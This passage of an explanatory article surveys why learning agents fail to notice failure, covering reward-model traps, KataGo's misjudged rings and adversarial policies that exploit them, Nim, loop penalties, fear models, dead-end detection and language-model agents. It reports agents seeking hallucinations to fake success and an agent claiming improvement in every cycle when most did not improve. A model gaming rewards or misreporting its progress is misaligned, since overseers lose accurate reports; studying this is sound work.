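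The outcome also depended on the exact wording of the language model's prompt. With a reworded prompt that meant nearly the same, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. The two prompts gave similar results on the ordinary score task, so that test wouldn't have revealed the difference. In a corrected task that didn't count success during hallucinations, Motif still performed well, though it succeeded less often.

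Continued feedback from the language model might not have helped, since it judged only the game's messages and the fault was in the other reward. Dharna and colleagues argue more generally that large pretrained models haven't solved the problem of exploitable objectives and can make it worse. Their 2026 collection includes agents that seek hallucinations to fake success.

### Keeping the hint without the trap

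People's sense of what is promising is useful information. Potential-based shaping would keep it by using each state's value as its potential and rewarding changes in value instead of the value itself.

The comparisons in Theorem 2 can't distinguish these two rewards. Both clips start in the same state, so subtracting that state's value from both totals doesn't change any preference. The trap arises because the fitted reward depends only on the state the agent reaches. A reward that also depended on the previous state could fit the same comparisons and be safe, but the data alone wouldn't make training choose it.

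A related idea is to interpret people's judgements as ratings of actions. An action's advantage is how much worse it is than the best action, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and worse ones have negative advantages. In the three-state example, moving on from the intermediate state has an advantage of 0, while staying there has an advantage of about −1.19, which combines the penalty of 1 with the average reward of 0.19 that the agent forgoes. An agent rewarded with these numbers would therefore head for the goal.

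According to Marklund and colleagues, W. Bradley Knox and others showed in 2024 that using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the best policies, but that agents did poorly in several environments when the fitted reward only approximated it. One plausible reason is that the best actions earn exactly 0, so a small error can make a worse action's reward positive. If a pointless action has a true advantage of −0.01 and the network overestimates it by 0.02, the action's reward becomes 0.01, and repeating it forever earns more than finishing.

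The most direct remedy is to correct the assumption about how people choose. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed a model in which a person's choice depends on both the rewards in a clip and the value of its final state. A program that fitted the two separately could train the agent on the rewards alone. But when a judge prefers a short clip that ends on a ladder, it is hard to tell whether the judge likes ladders or expects a treasure, and perfect separation may be too difficult, according to the 2025 paper. In the three-state example, with a goal worth 1,000 points and an ε of 0.01, a program that left just over 1% of the weight on value would still produce an agent that never goes to the goal.

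## Board games: programs that do not see they are losing

In Go and chess, the program's reward comes from the result of the game, not from people's judgements. It receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its designers want it to win, so there is no faulty proxy for it to exploit. But its value estimate can still be wrong, so that it plays on for many moves in a lost position while its estimated chance of winning stays high.

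Board games are a good place to study this fault because a program's value estimate is effectively a probability of winning, which researchers can follow from move to move and compare with the result.

### Two networks and a search

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) entirely through self-play, and several strong open-source programs copy its design. It has three parts:

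- The policy network gives each legal move a probability, which is higher for moves that look promising.
- The value network estimates the result from a position, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
- The tree search uses both networks to look ahead.

The search consists of many short simulations. In each one, the program starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined yet. The value network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move on the way there, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

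$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the running average for move $a$ in position $s$, $P(s,a)$ is its probability according to the policy network, $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high probability and few simulations. After the simulations, the program plays the move it tried most often.

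During training, the policy network learns to imitate the search's choices, and the value network learns to predict the winner of each self-play game. Better networks improve the search, which produces better games to learn from. AlphaGo's policy network instead learned first to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play (Silver, 2016).

The search spends few simulations on a move to which the policy network assigns a very low probability. If $c$ is 1.5 and the network gives an untried move a probability of 0.1%, the move's bonus is only 0.015 after 100 simulations and 0.15 after 10,000, and trying the move once halves it.

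### Errors that search can't average out

Search corrects many of the networks' mistakes. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe a chess position in which White can force checkmate in two moves. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, gave a probability of 61% to a different move and 16% to the right one. The search found the checkmate after examining 15 positions.

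In another position, White could force checkmate in five moves. The policy network gave the right first move a probability of 16.5%, about the same as before, but it preferred a wrong move, and the value network rated the right move no higher than the wrong one. The search examined more than a million positions without finding the checkmate. According to Zhou and Riis, a traditional chess engine would typically find it almost instantly.

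The averaging in the search explains some of this. Suppose a program has only a 5% chance of winning, but the value network gives about 90% for the current position and every continuation the search reaches, with random errors of about 5 percentage points. Averaging $n$ independent errors shrinks them by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so after 10,000 evaluations the random part is about 0.05 points. More search makes the estimate steadier but doesn't reduce the shared error of 85 points.

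The search can correct a shared error if some line of moves reaches the end of the game or a position that the value network judges correctly. But if the trouble doesn't show until 20 moves later and each turn offers three plausible moves, there are about 3.5 billion lines to check.

Such shared errors are likely for kinds of position that rarely occur in training. Trudeau (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, notes that the accuracy of the value estimates depends on which positions the program has trained on, and that AlphaZero starts its self-play games from the opening position. If an opponent steers the game into an unusual position, most positions the search can reach will be unusual in the same way.

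### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol and won the first three. According to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's account of the match (Hassabis, 2016), it held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game. Lee then played move 78, which the commentators called brilliant, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote in posts quoted in WGBH's *After Three Losses Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) that AlphaGo made the mistake at move 79, when its value network's output was about 70%. The output fell sharply at move 87, eight moves later (four by each player). Hassabis had first written that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well, but clarified that he meant only the value network's output. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

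A program that estimates its chance of winning at 70% should lose three such games in ten, so the loss alone doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. The sudden fall in the estimate is better evidence. If Hassabis is right that the mistake was at move 79, Lee's later moves only brought the game to positions where the value network could detect it.

DeepMind later fixed this weakness. Aja Huang of DeepMind said in June 2016 that the corrected program kept its advantage after Lee's 78th move, according to an account of the match that the publisher O'Reilly links to. We can't tell from this fix how many similar weaknesses were left, or from a single game how often they matter.

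### Losing a thousand games the same way

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's networks but had to follow the normal rules of Go.

Their first adversary exploited KataGo's policy network passing too early, which ends the game. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search, but lost all 1,000 games after the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early.

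The second adversary found a more serious weakness. When KataGo's stones form a large ring, its value network often treats them as safe although the opponent can capture them. The table shows how often this adversary won as the researchers increased KataGo's search.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
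| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the rule against early passing only in the first two rows, but the rule made little difference. Without it, the adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 simulations, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps, but ten million simulations take over an hour per move even on a high-end home computer.

For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate then fell sharply, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games it swung back and forth before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident. By the time KataGo's estimate was right, the capture had usually decided the game.

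The adversary is a weak player that loses even to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would normally make it almost impossible for the bot to lose.

KataGo's weights were frozen in these tests, so losing one game did not correct its misjudgement in the next. Within each game, its value network predicted a win until it was too late to save the game, so nothing prompted the program to change strategy.

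### What happened when KataGo learned from its defeats

From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix this weakness by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions it misjudged. A later network, using 32 simulations per move, won all 50 test games against the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, which now used 4,096 simulations per move, by exploiting a slightly different form of the weakness.

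In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on newer versions of KataGo and tried two others. For the first, they had an attacker and a defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the second, they used a different type of neural network from KataGo's.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Its main developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether stones are safe that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players using 32,768 simulations per move.

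| Defence | Defender's simulations per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra training positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table exploited ring-shaped groups. At 512 simulations, the transformer lost 2.5% of games even to Wang and colleagues' original adversary, which had never trained against it.

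Over the nine rounds, each new defender soon learned to beat the previous attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 simulations. The next attacker then usually found a variation that worked, such as a ring of another size or with different stones inside it. A human player can defend against all these variations about equally easily. These defences apparently failed because the defenders had learned about particular rings without learning the general principle.

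Another attacker found a different weakness in the December 2023 network and won 91% of games at 512 simulations. KataGo kept giving away two stones when a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from capturing one back. The network misjudged these positions even though its input includes which moves the rule forbids.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the ring problem. If neither side has learned that a ring is vulnerable, neither will try to capture one, so no game produces the prediction error that would correct their estimate of the ring's safety. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it mainly by ruling out convolutional networks as the cause, and they tested only one alternative.

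The defences offered some protection. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make attacks on KataGo require too much computation to be practical. They also caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

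### A game with a known answer

Nobody knows the best move in every Go position, but Nim, a much simpler game, has an exact rule for choosing the best move. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single pile, and whoever takes the last counter of all the piles wins.

Suppose the piles contain 3, 4 and 5 counters. The rule starts by writing each number as a sum of fours, twos and ones:

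| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A position is lost for the player about to move if every total is even. Here the total for the twos is odd, so the player can win by making it even without disturbing the others. The only way is to take 2 counters from the pile of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5. (The same change to the other piles would mean adding counters.)

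This works because each move changes only one pile. If all the totals are even, any move must make at least one odd, and the other player can always make them all even again. With no counters left, every total is 0, so the player who keeps the totals even takes the last counter. For example, if the opponent removes the whole pile of 4, the player takes 4 from the pile of 5. That leaves two piles of one counter each, so the opponent has to take one and the player takes the last.

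The rule for who is winning at Nim depends on parity (whether a number is odd or even), which neural networks have trouble learning. Suppose there are ten piles, each with either one counter or none. The player to move wins if the number of counters is odd. If one pile is hidden and equally likely to have a counter or not, the other nine give no information about who is winning. In Go or chess, seeing most of the board is usually enough to make a reasonable guess.

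Self-play makes the problem harder. The program labels every position in a game by who eventually won, but in Nim a single mistake changes who should win. Games early in training are full of mistakes, so many of the labels are wrong.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) reports that their study first appeared in 2022 and that the journal *Machine Learning* published it in 2026. The smallest board had piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The second added a pile of 11, and the third added a further pile of 13. The program used 50 simulations per move on the smallest board, 60 on the second and 100 on the third.

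| Piles | Possible positions | Positions the value network judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% |

The 90% is not very impressive, because a network that always predicted a win would also be right 90% of the time with five piles. By the exact rule, only 384 of the 3,840 five-pile positions are lost for the player to move. With seven piles, such a network would be right about 94% of the time on positions drawn uniformly at random from all possible ones.

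The policy network's results are easier to interpret. With five piles, it found the best move much more often than random guessing did, but with seven it was hardly better than chance.

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of skill. A champion can get the best possible result from the game's starting position, while an expert can find the best move in any position. Their example is a board with one pile of 2 counters and 100 piles of 1. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger pile. After that, every move removes a single counter, so no later choice affects the result. A program can become champion of this game by memorising one move, but an expert would have to be able to tell whether the number of remaining piles is odd or even, however many there are.

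The program played fairly well on the smaller boards. In the starting position with five piles, the policy network gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%, and with six piles, 92.8%. With seven piles, the policy network gave all moves similar probabilities, and the value network rated every resulting position as roughly even. Three moves win from that starting position, but the search didn't settle on any of them even after four million simulations.

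Neither program has a signal when it is losing, but the reasons differ. KataGo's value network predicted the wrong result with near certainty, whereas the network for seven piles gave the search no useful guidance.

The search can fail badly even on the smallest board. With piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take 7 from the pile of 9. The policy network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking 8 instead. The value network correctly evaluated that move as losing, but the search still didn't find the winning one. It tried the winning move only once whether it ran 64, 256 or 65,536 simulations, and about nine times in four million.

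The value network probably undervalued the winning move too, since a good result on the first try would have raised the move's average value and led the search to try it again. In a position with six piles, the policy network also favoured losing moves, but less strongly, and the search favoured the winning move after 65,536 simulations and with near certainty after four million.

Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments to test whether parity was the cause. In the first, they replaced the networks with tables that had a separate entry for every five-pile position. The table for choosing moves was about twice as accurate as the policy network, but the table of values was no better than the value network, so the networks' trouble with parity can't explain all the errors.

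In the second control, each player could take counters only from their own piles. The best plan is always to take one counter, because the player with more turns left wins. The program learned this within ten rounds of training. Zhou and Riis see this as evidence that parity was the obstacle. But the new game is also much easier in general, and both controls used only the smallest board. They didn't test a wide range of networks and settings, and they say they aren't trying to prove that such programs can't master Nim.

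### Showing the network what changed

Søren Riis has since tried giving the network the previous position as well as the current one. *NIM*, a demonstration page from Queen Mary University of London, compares the two approaches. A network given only the current position tended to stay near chance, while one given both could learn a simpler rule based on what had changed between the two.

In the earlier example, the player left piles of 1, 4 and 5, so every total was even. The opponent then removed the pile of 4. Only the total for the fours changed, so the player has to make the same change in another pile, by taking 4 from the pile of 5. The network can compute this move from the one pile that changed, without counting across the whole board.

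However, the shortcut works only if the totals were even before the opponent's move. This is true for a player who has made no mistakes so far, but not in every position. The extra information should therefore be more useful for making a program a champion than for making it an expert.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, also tested a version with several past positions, using two other games with known answers. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four of their own. In Chomp, they take turns choosing a square from a rectangular bar and removing it along with everything above it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned corner square loses.

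Chomp, like Nim, is an impartial game, meaning that both players always have the same moves available. Each position has a Grundy number, which can be calculated by working back from the end of the game. If the number is 0, the player to move will lose against perfect play.

Kong and colleagues found that the ordinary AlphaZero method produced strong but not perfect play in both games. They also trained a version whose policy network learned partly from a perfect solver's moves. They list the moves of one game of Chomp, on a 10 by 11 board, in which this version played both sides. All 12 of the first player's moves were optimal.

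That is a long sequence to get right, so the network can evidently guide a search to perfect play when its training includes correct answers. But a game from the starting position tests only whether the program is a champion, not whether it is an expert. The method also needs a solver. Nobody has one for the whole game of Go, and when a game does have one, there is little practical need for the trained program.

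### When every move wins

A program can judge a position correctly and still make no progress. Suppose White can checkmate at once, or move the king back and forth and checkmate later. With no discounting, a win is worth 1 whenever it comes, so both moves have a value of 1 and the program has no reason to prefer the checkmate.

The same is true on the next turn. A program that follows these values could put off the checkmate again and again, even though it estimates the result of best play perfectly. This unproductive loop contains no reward. In practice, the policy network's preferences and small errors in the value estimates decide which winning move the program plays. In chess, waiting too long can also turn the win into a draw, because the rules allow a draw after repeated positions or after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

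Discounting makes the program favour faster wins, but it can also make it choose a risky quick win over a certain slow one. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the discount factor is 0.99 per move. A certain win 30 moves away is then worth 0.74. A gamble on the next move with a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing is worth 0.99 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.79, so the program would take the gamble.

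In Go, a related problem is that AlphaZero may play moves that lower its final score, because it gets the same reward for any win, whatever the margin (Pasqualini, Amato and Fantozzi, 2022, *Score Vs. Winrate In Score-based Games*). For example, it would choose a move with a 99% chance of winning by half a point over one with a 98% chance of winning by 20 points. This is sensible if only winning matters, but it makes the program a poor teacher for someone who wants to know the best move.

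The developers of Leela Chess Zero added a third output to the network, the moves-left head. According to Haque (2021), it predicts how many more moves the game will last, counting each player's moves separately. A program could use this prediction to break ties between winning moves. If it subtracted 0.001 from a winning move's value for each remaining move it predicted, a win in 5 moves would score 0.995 and a win in 60 would score 0.94. The penalty is small enough that the program would still avoid most gambles.

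A tie-breaker like this helps only if the position really is won. If KataGo used one while its value network wrongly predicted a win, it would choose the moves that seemed to win fastest.

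## Getting an agent to notice that it is failing

KataGo's only sign that it was losing was its own value estimate, which stayed wrong until shortly before the end. Engineers can add a check that doesn't depend on this estimate, such as a clock, a record of visited states, or a second network trained on past disasters. Each check misses some failures and can raise false alarms that stop the agent from doing something the task requires.

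### Time limits and resets

The simplest check is a time limit. It ends a loop whatever the cause and returns the agent to a starting state, where it may do something else. Pleines and colleagues gave their Pokémon agent extra time for each event it completed, so it ran out of time sooner when it stopped making progress.

What the agent learns from a cut-off depends on how the program treats it. At the locked door, each failed push lowered the estimate by only 1%, because the learning target still contained the old estimate. Suppose the episode now stops after every ten pushes, and the program treats this as the end of the game. Every tenth push then has a target of 0 and lowers the estimate by 10%, so the agent switches to the other route after 40 pushes instead of 69.

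But the same rule penalises a good plan that takes 12 steps. The cut-off comes before the agent reaches the reward, and the program lowers the estimate for whatever the agent was doing at step ten. Programmers can avoid this by treating the cut-off as an interruption and keeping the estimate of future reward in the target. However, the agent then no longer learns from the cut-off when it is failing, and it is back to 69 pushes.

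An agent with frozen weights learns nothing from a reset. If its policy and the environment are both deterministic and it restarts from the same state, it will end up in the same loop.

### Penalties for going round in circles

A program can also look for the loop itself. Wagner, Arndt and colleagues (2023), in *Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning*, keep a history of each episode. When the agent returns to a state it has already visited, the step that led back there gets a reward of −1. The penalty applies again at every further return, so it never wears off. The agent learns from

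$$r = \rho\, r_{\text{ex}} + r_{\text{cycle}}$$

where $r_{\text{ex}}$ is the task's reward, ρ (rho) is its weight and $r_{\text{cycle}}$ is the penalty.

At the locked door, every failed push leaves the agent where it was, so every push now brings a penalty of 1. With ρ at 1 and the same settings as before, the agent switches after 29 pushes instead of 69. The penalty also helps if the agent has never tried the other route and gives it an estimate of 0, because the estimate for pushing now falls below 0 at the 69th push. At the rattling door, the penalty cancels the reward of 1 for each rattle, but a reward of 2 per rattle would still trap the agent.

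Wagner and colleagues also look for loops in smaller parts of the agent's view. They crop each observation to five sizes, from 9 by 9 squares down to 2 by 1, and keep a separate table of estimates for each size. An agent that walks into a wall sees the same two squares before and after, which counts as a loop in the smallest view. The agent can then apply what it learned to every wall that looks the same, without bumping into each one.

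Wagner and colleagues tested the method in MiniGrid, the set of small grid worlds used in the curiosity experiments, and in MiniHack, a set of tasks based on NetHack. In one MiniGrid world, agents with the loop penalty had found the goal after 10,000 steps of training, while agents with random exploration or a count bonus hadn't. They also report that only their agent learned to complete MiniHack's river-crossing task, though each result comes from just three training runs.

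The method did worse in worlds where objects came in random colours. It stores each observation as a separate table entry, so it treats a red key and a blue key as unrelated. When all objects were the same colour, it learned faster than a strong neural-network method in two larger versions of a task where it had struggled.

The obvious false alarm is a return trip. Suppose a key lies at the end of a five-square corridor and the door it opens is back at the entrance. The walk back brings a total penalty of 5, unless the state includes whether the agent is carrying the key, in which case the squares count as new. Finishing a MiniGrid task earns a reward of at most 1, so with the penalty, ρ would have to be above 5 for the trip to be worth making, even without discounting. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because its rewards cancel over a round trip.

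The penalty can also miss a loop that would be obvious to a person. The animated flowers that trapped Whidden's Pokémon agent constantly produced new screens, so an exact comparison would have found no repetition. Wagner and colleagues suggest comparing complex images approximately, but they leave this to later work.

### A learned danger signal

Sometimes an agent learns to avoid a failure but later forgets. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied this in DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. Once the agent has learned to avoid a fatal mistake, examples of that mistake become rare in its training data. The network's estimates for those situations then drift, and eventually the agent makes the mistake again.

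Their simplest example is a player on a hill. The player's position is a number from 0 to 1, each move changes it by about 0.01, and the reward at each step equals the position. A player who goes past either end falls off, which ends the episode. A DQN agent soon learned to stay on the hill. With more training, it began to move right every time, towards the higher rewards, and fell off the edge.

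Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model. Whenever the agent has a catastrophe, the program stores the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that episode as safe. The number of states it counts as dangerous is the fear radius. The fear model trains on equal numbers of both kinds, so dangerous states never become rare in its training data. Its output $F(s')$, between 0 and 1, then lowers the learning target:

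$$y = r + \max_b Q(s',b) - \lambda\,F(s')$$

Here λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty, and the formula leaves out discounting.

On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 episodes. When the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, a fear radius of five steps often failed because the fear model detected danger only once the pole was certain to fall. A radius of 20 steps gave the agent time to react.

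The Atari results are mixed. In Freeway, the plain agent never scored, but the agent with the fear model did. In Asteroids, the fear model brought higher scores and fewer deaths. In Seaquest, it brought higher scores but about as many deaths, even though it is meant to prevent them. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to sacrifice lives for points.

They also proved that fear lowers the average reward per step by at most λε, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger zones. With the Atari setting of λ = 0.5 and 2% of the time in danger, the loss is at most 0.01. On the hill λ was 40, and the same 2% would allow a loss of 0.8, most of the possible reward. So the guarantee is weak when the penalty is large and the task requires some danger.

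Training on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states makes false alarms more likely. Suppose 1% of all states are dangerous, and a certain kind of screen appears in 10% of the dangerous states and 1% of the safe ones. A state with that screen is dangerous about 9% of the time. In the balanced training data it is dangerous about 91% of the time, so the fear model will learn to rate it as very likely to be dangerous.

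The program also needs a way to recognise a catastrophe. Losing a life is easy to detect, but the Pokémon agents that kept healing in a cave never experienced a catastrophe they could learn from. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) describes a related reward that uses a memory of earlier interactions to help estimate the agent's fear.

### States with no way back

Several steps before the pole fell, the agent could no longer save it. A state from which failure is certain, whatever the agent does, is called a dead end, and an agent can reach one long before it fails. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for recognising such states.

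The method learns a second value estimate from a separate reward, which is −1 for entering a bad ending and 0 otherwise. It does not discount this reward, so a failure counts fully however far away it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, a certain failure 20 steps away would have the same value as a 12% risk of immediate failure.

If the agent always acts as well as possible afterwards, the value $Q_D(s,a)$ has a simple meaning, which Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, derive:

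$$-Q_D(s,a) = P_D + F_D + M_D$$

- $P_D$ is the probability that the action leads to a dead end.
- $F_D$ is the probability that it leads straight to a bad ending.
- $M_D$ is the probability of a bad ending later through bad luck, despite the best possible actions.

The sum is therefore the lowest achievable probability of failure after taking that action. It equals 1 for every action if and only if the agent is in a dead end. The rule for avoiding dead ends limits how often the policy $\pi$ may choose the action:

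$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

If an action leads to a dead end 80% of the time, its $Q_D$ is at most −0.8, and the agent may choose it at most 20% of the time. The agent may never choose an action that always leads to a dead end.

This matters most when many dead ends lie between the agent and a distant reward. Suppose the agent has to cross a bridge in ten steps, and at each step one of two moves takes it over the side. An agent that moves at random gets across once in 1,024 attempts on average. With an accurate $Q_D$, the rule forbids the ten fatal moves and the agent always gets across. But the agent first has to fall off a number of times to learn $Q_D$.

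The 2021 study applied the method to hospital records of patients with sepsis. The researchers also trained a second network to estimate whether recovery was still possible. They report that 12% of treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, and that the estimates showed serious deterioration 4 to 8 hours before doctors intervened. The results are promising, but they come from old records, which can't show what would have happened if doctors had chosen other treatments.

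Learned estimates never reach exactly −1, so the program needs a threshold. In a small grid example, with the tables of estimates more than 90% trained, a threshold of −0.7 separated most dead ends from other states. Moving the threshold closer to 0 catches more dead ends but also mislabels more of the other states as dead ends.

Judging a state by how the agent behaves now can also cause false alarms. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) points out that an earlier method, which estimates risk under the current policy, can mark a safe state as a dead end because the agent hasn't yet learned the way out. The agent then avoids that state and never learns the way out. Estimating risk under the best possible recovery avoids this in theory, but the program has to learn that recovery too.

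The method doesn't detect most unproductive loops. The agent at the locked door isn't in a dead end, because the other route is still open. The method also doesn't detect a sealed room where the agent never reaches a bad ending, because $Q_D$ is 0 there, the value for perfect safety. The original theory excludes such rooms by assuming that every state can lead to some ending. The second network could help here, because its estimate of reaching a good outcome would also be 0. A time limit that counts as a bad ending could help too.

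### Testing whether the world has changed

The locked door needs a different test, one that asks whether the agent is still getting what it predicted. A program can add up the shortfalls:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} - \delta_t - k\big)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the latest prediction error, which is negative when the result is worse than the agent expected, and $k$ is a small allowance for ordinary variation. When the total $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$, the program raises an alarm. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum test.

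The first failed push at the door gives an error of −1, and the next few errors are only slightly smaller. With $k$ at 0.2 and $h$ at 3, the alarm goes off at the fourth push. If the program then raises the learning rate from 0.1 to 1, the agent switches after seven more pushes, for a total of 11, compared with 69 without the test.

Bad luck can set off the same alarm. In the earlier example, an action gives a reward of 20 or 0 with equal probability until it stops giving any reward. A test that requires seven zeros in a row will raise a false alarm about once every 254 tries. Each extra zero required roughly doubles the time between false alarms, so requiring ten stretches it to about 2,046 tries, but the agent must then fail ten times before it reacts to a real change.

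Progress can also cause false alarms. An agent that reaches a new part of a game will probably predict poorly there, even though the game's rules haven't changed. If the program responds by making the agent explore at random, the agent may lose the skill that got it there.

The test also catches only failures that bring the agent less reward than it predicted. It would have missed the failure to find Sutton's short cut, which agents found only with the bonus in Dyna-Q+, and the boat that circled for points. If there is no reward signal after training, a program could still test predictions of what the agent will observe next.

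### Agents that can describe their own failure

Unlike the agents discussed so far, a language-model agent chooses each action after reading a written record of its earlier observations and actions. The surrounding software, called a harness, supplies this record. The model's weights stay fixed during the task, but the harness keeps adding to the record. On its hundredth attempt to get through a door, the model can therefore read a description of the previous 99 and write that it is stuck.

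In practice it may write something else. The ARC Prize Foundation examined 160 runs by two language models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar games. Both models had scored below 1%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that a newer model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, so these results are already dated, but the older runs still show how a written record can fail to correct an agent.

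The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. At least two people solved each of the 135 environments without special training. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models often noticed what a single action did but couldn't combine such observations into a working account of the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 found within six steps that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring.

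The clearest case of persistence comes from a game about pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus 4.7 played the first level on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character, but the level was simple enough to solve anyway, in 37 actions. The model took this success as confirmation, turned its theory into a rule of clicking each target to fill it, and got stuck in a loop of clicks on the second level.

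This resembles the CoinRun agent's habit of running right, but the Opus error arose within one run, without any change to the model's weights. The error was in the written record, so deleting a few sentences might have removed it.

In another game, Opus 4.7 found the right way to rotate and place objects at step 23, but then started tracking a progress bar that didn't exist, in effect inventing its own proxy reward. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout because the two looked a little alike.

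GPT-5.5 also had the opposite fault. In a game involving mirrored movement, it noticed the mirroring but kept considering Tetris, Frogger and other games instead of acting on the right idea. A reminder to question its theory would probably help an agent like Opus 4.7 but worsen this fault in one like GPT-5.5, a trade-off much like the one with the learning rate.

The Decoder's article doesn't report how many of the 160 runs showed each error, so its examples can't show how common each error was. The models' written reasoning may also leave out some of what produced their actions.

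### When an agent grades its own progress

An agent that describes its own progress can report progress it hasn't made. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this by asking a language-model agent to improve a website so that more visitors would sign up. The visitors were simulated by a program that the agent couldn't access, which calculated signups from four properties of the site: whether it had a clear button to click, the page size, the length of the text and the number of steps to sign up.

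In each cycle the agent changed the site, and an evaluator decided whether to keep the change. If the evaluator rejected it, the site went back to its previous version. Park and Choi compared three evaluators:

- The first relied on the agent's own report, and kept any real change that came with a reason.
- The second was a stronger language model. It read the files, the changes and its own past verdicts, with instructions to reject changes unless it saw good evidence.
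- The third kept a change only if the simulated signups rose.

Each version ran three times, for six cycles each time, giving 54 cycles in total. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but in 30 (56%) the number of signups stayed the same or fell. The table gives totals for accepted changes and averages for signups, which started at 33.3.

| Evaluator | Unhelpful changes accepted | Improvements accepted | Highest signups reached | Signups at the end |
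|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Signup count | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In one run, the first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104, mostly by removing unnecessary steps and rewriting the page. The next three added things like a customer testimonial, which sounded sensible but lowered signups in the simulator to 91. The agent recorded all six changes as improvements.

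The perfect results in the last row follow from the setup, because that evaluator used the measure that defines success. The results in the first row also follow partly from the setup, because that evaluator had no way to reject a change the agent had made and explained. The second row is the most informative, because the stronger model had everything except the signup count and still accepted harmful changes and rejected helpful ones.

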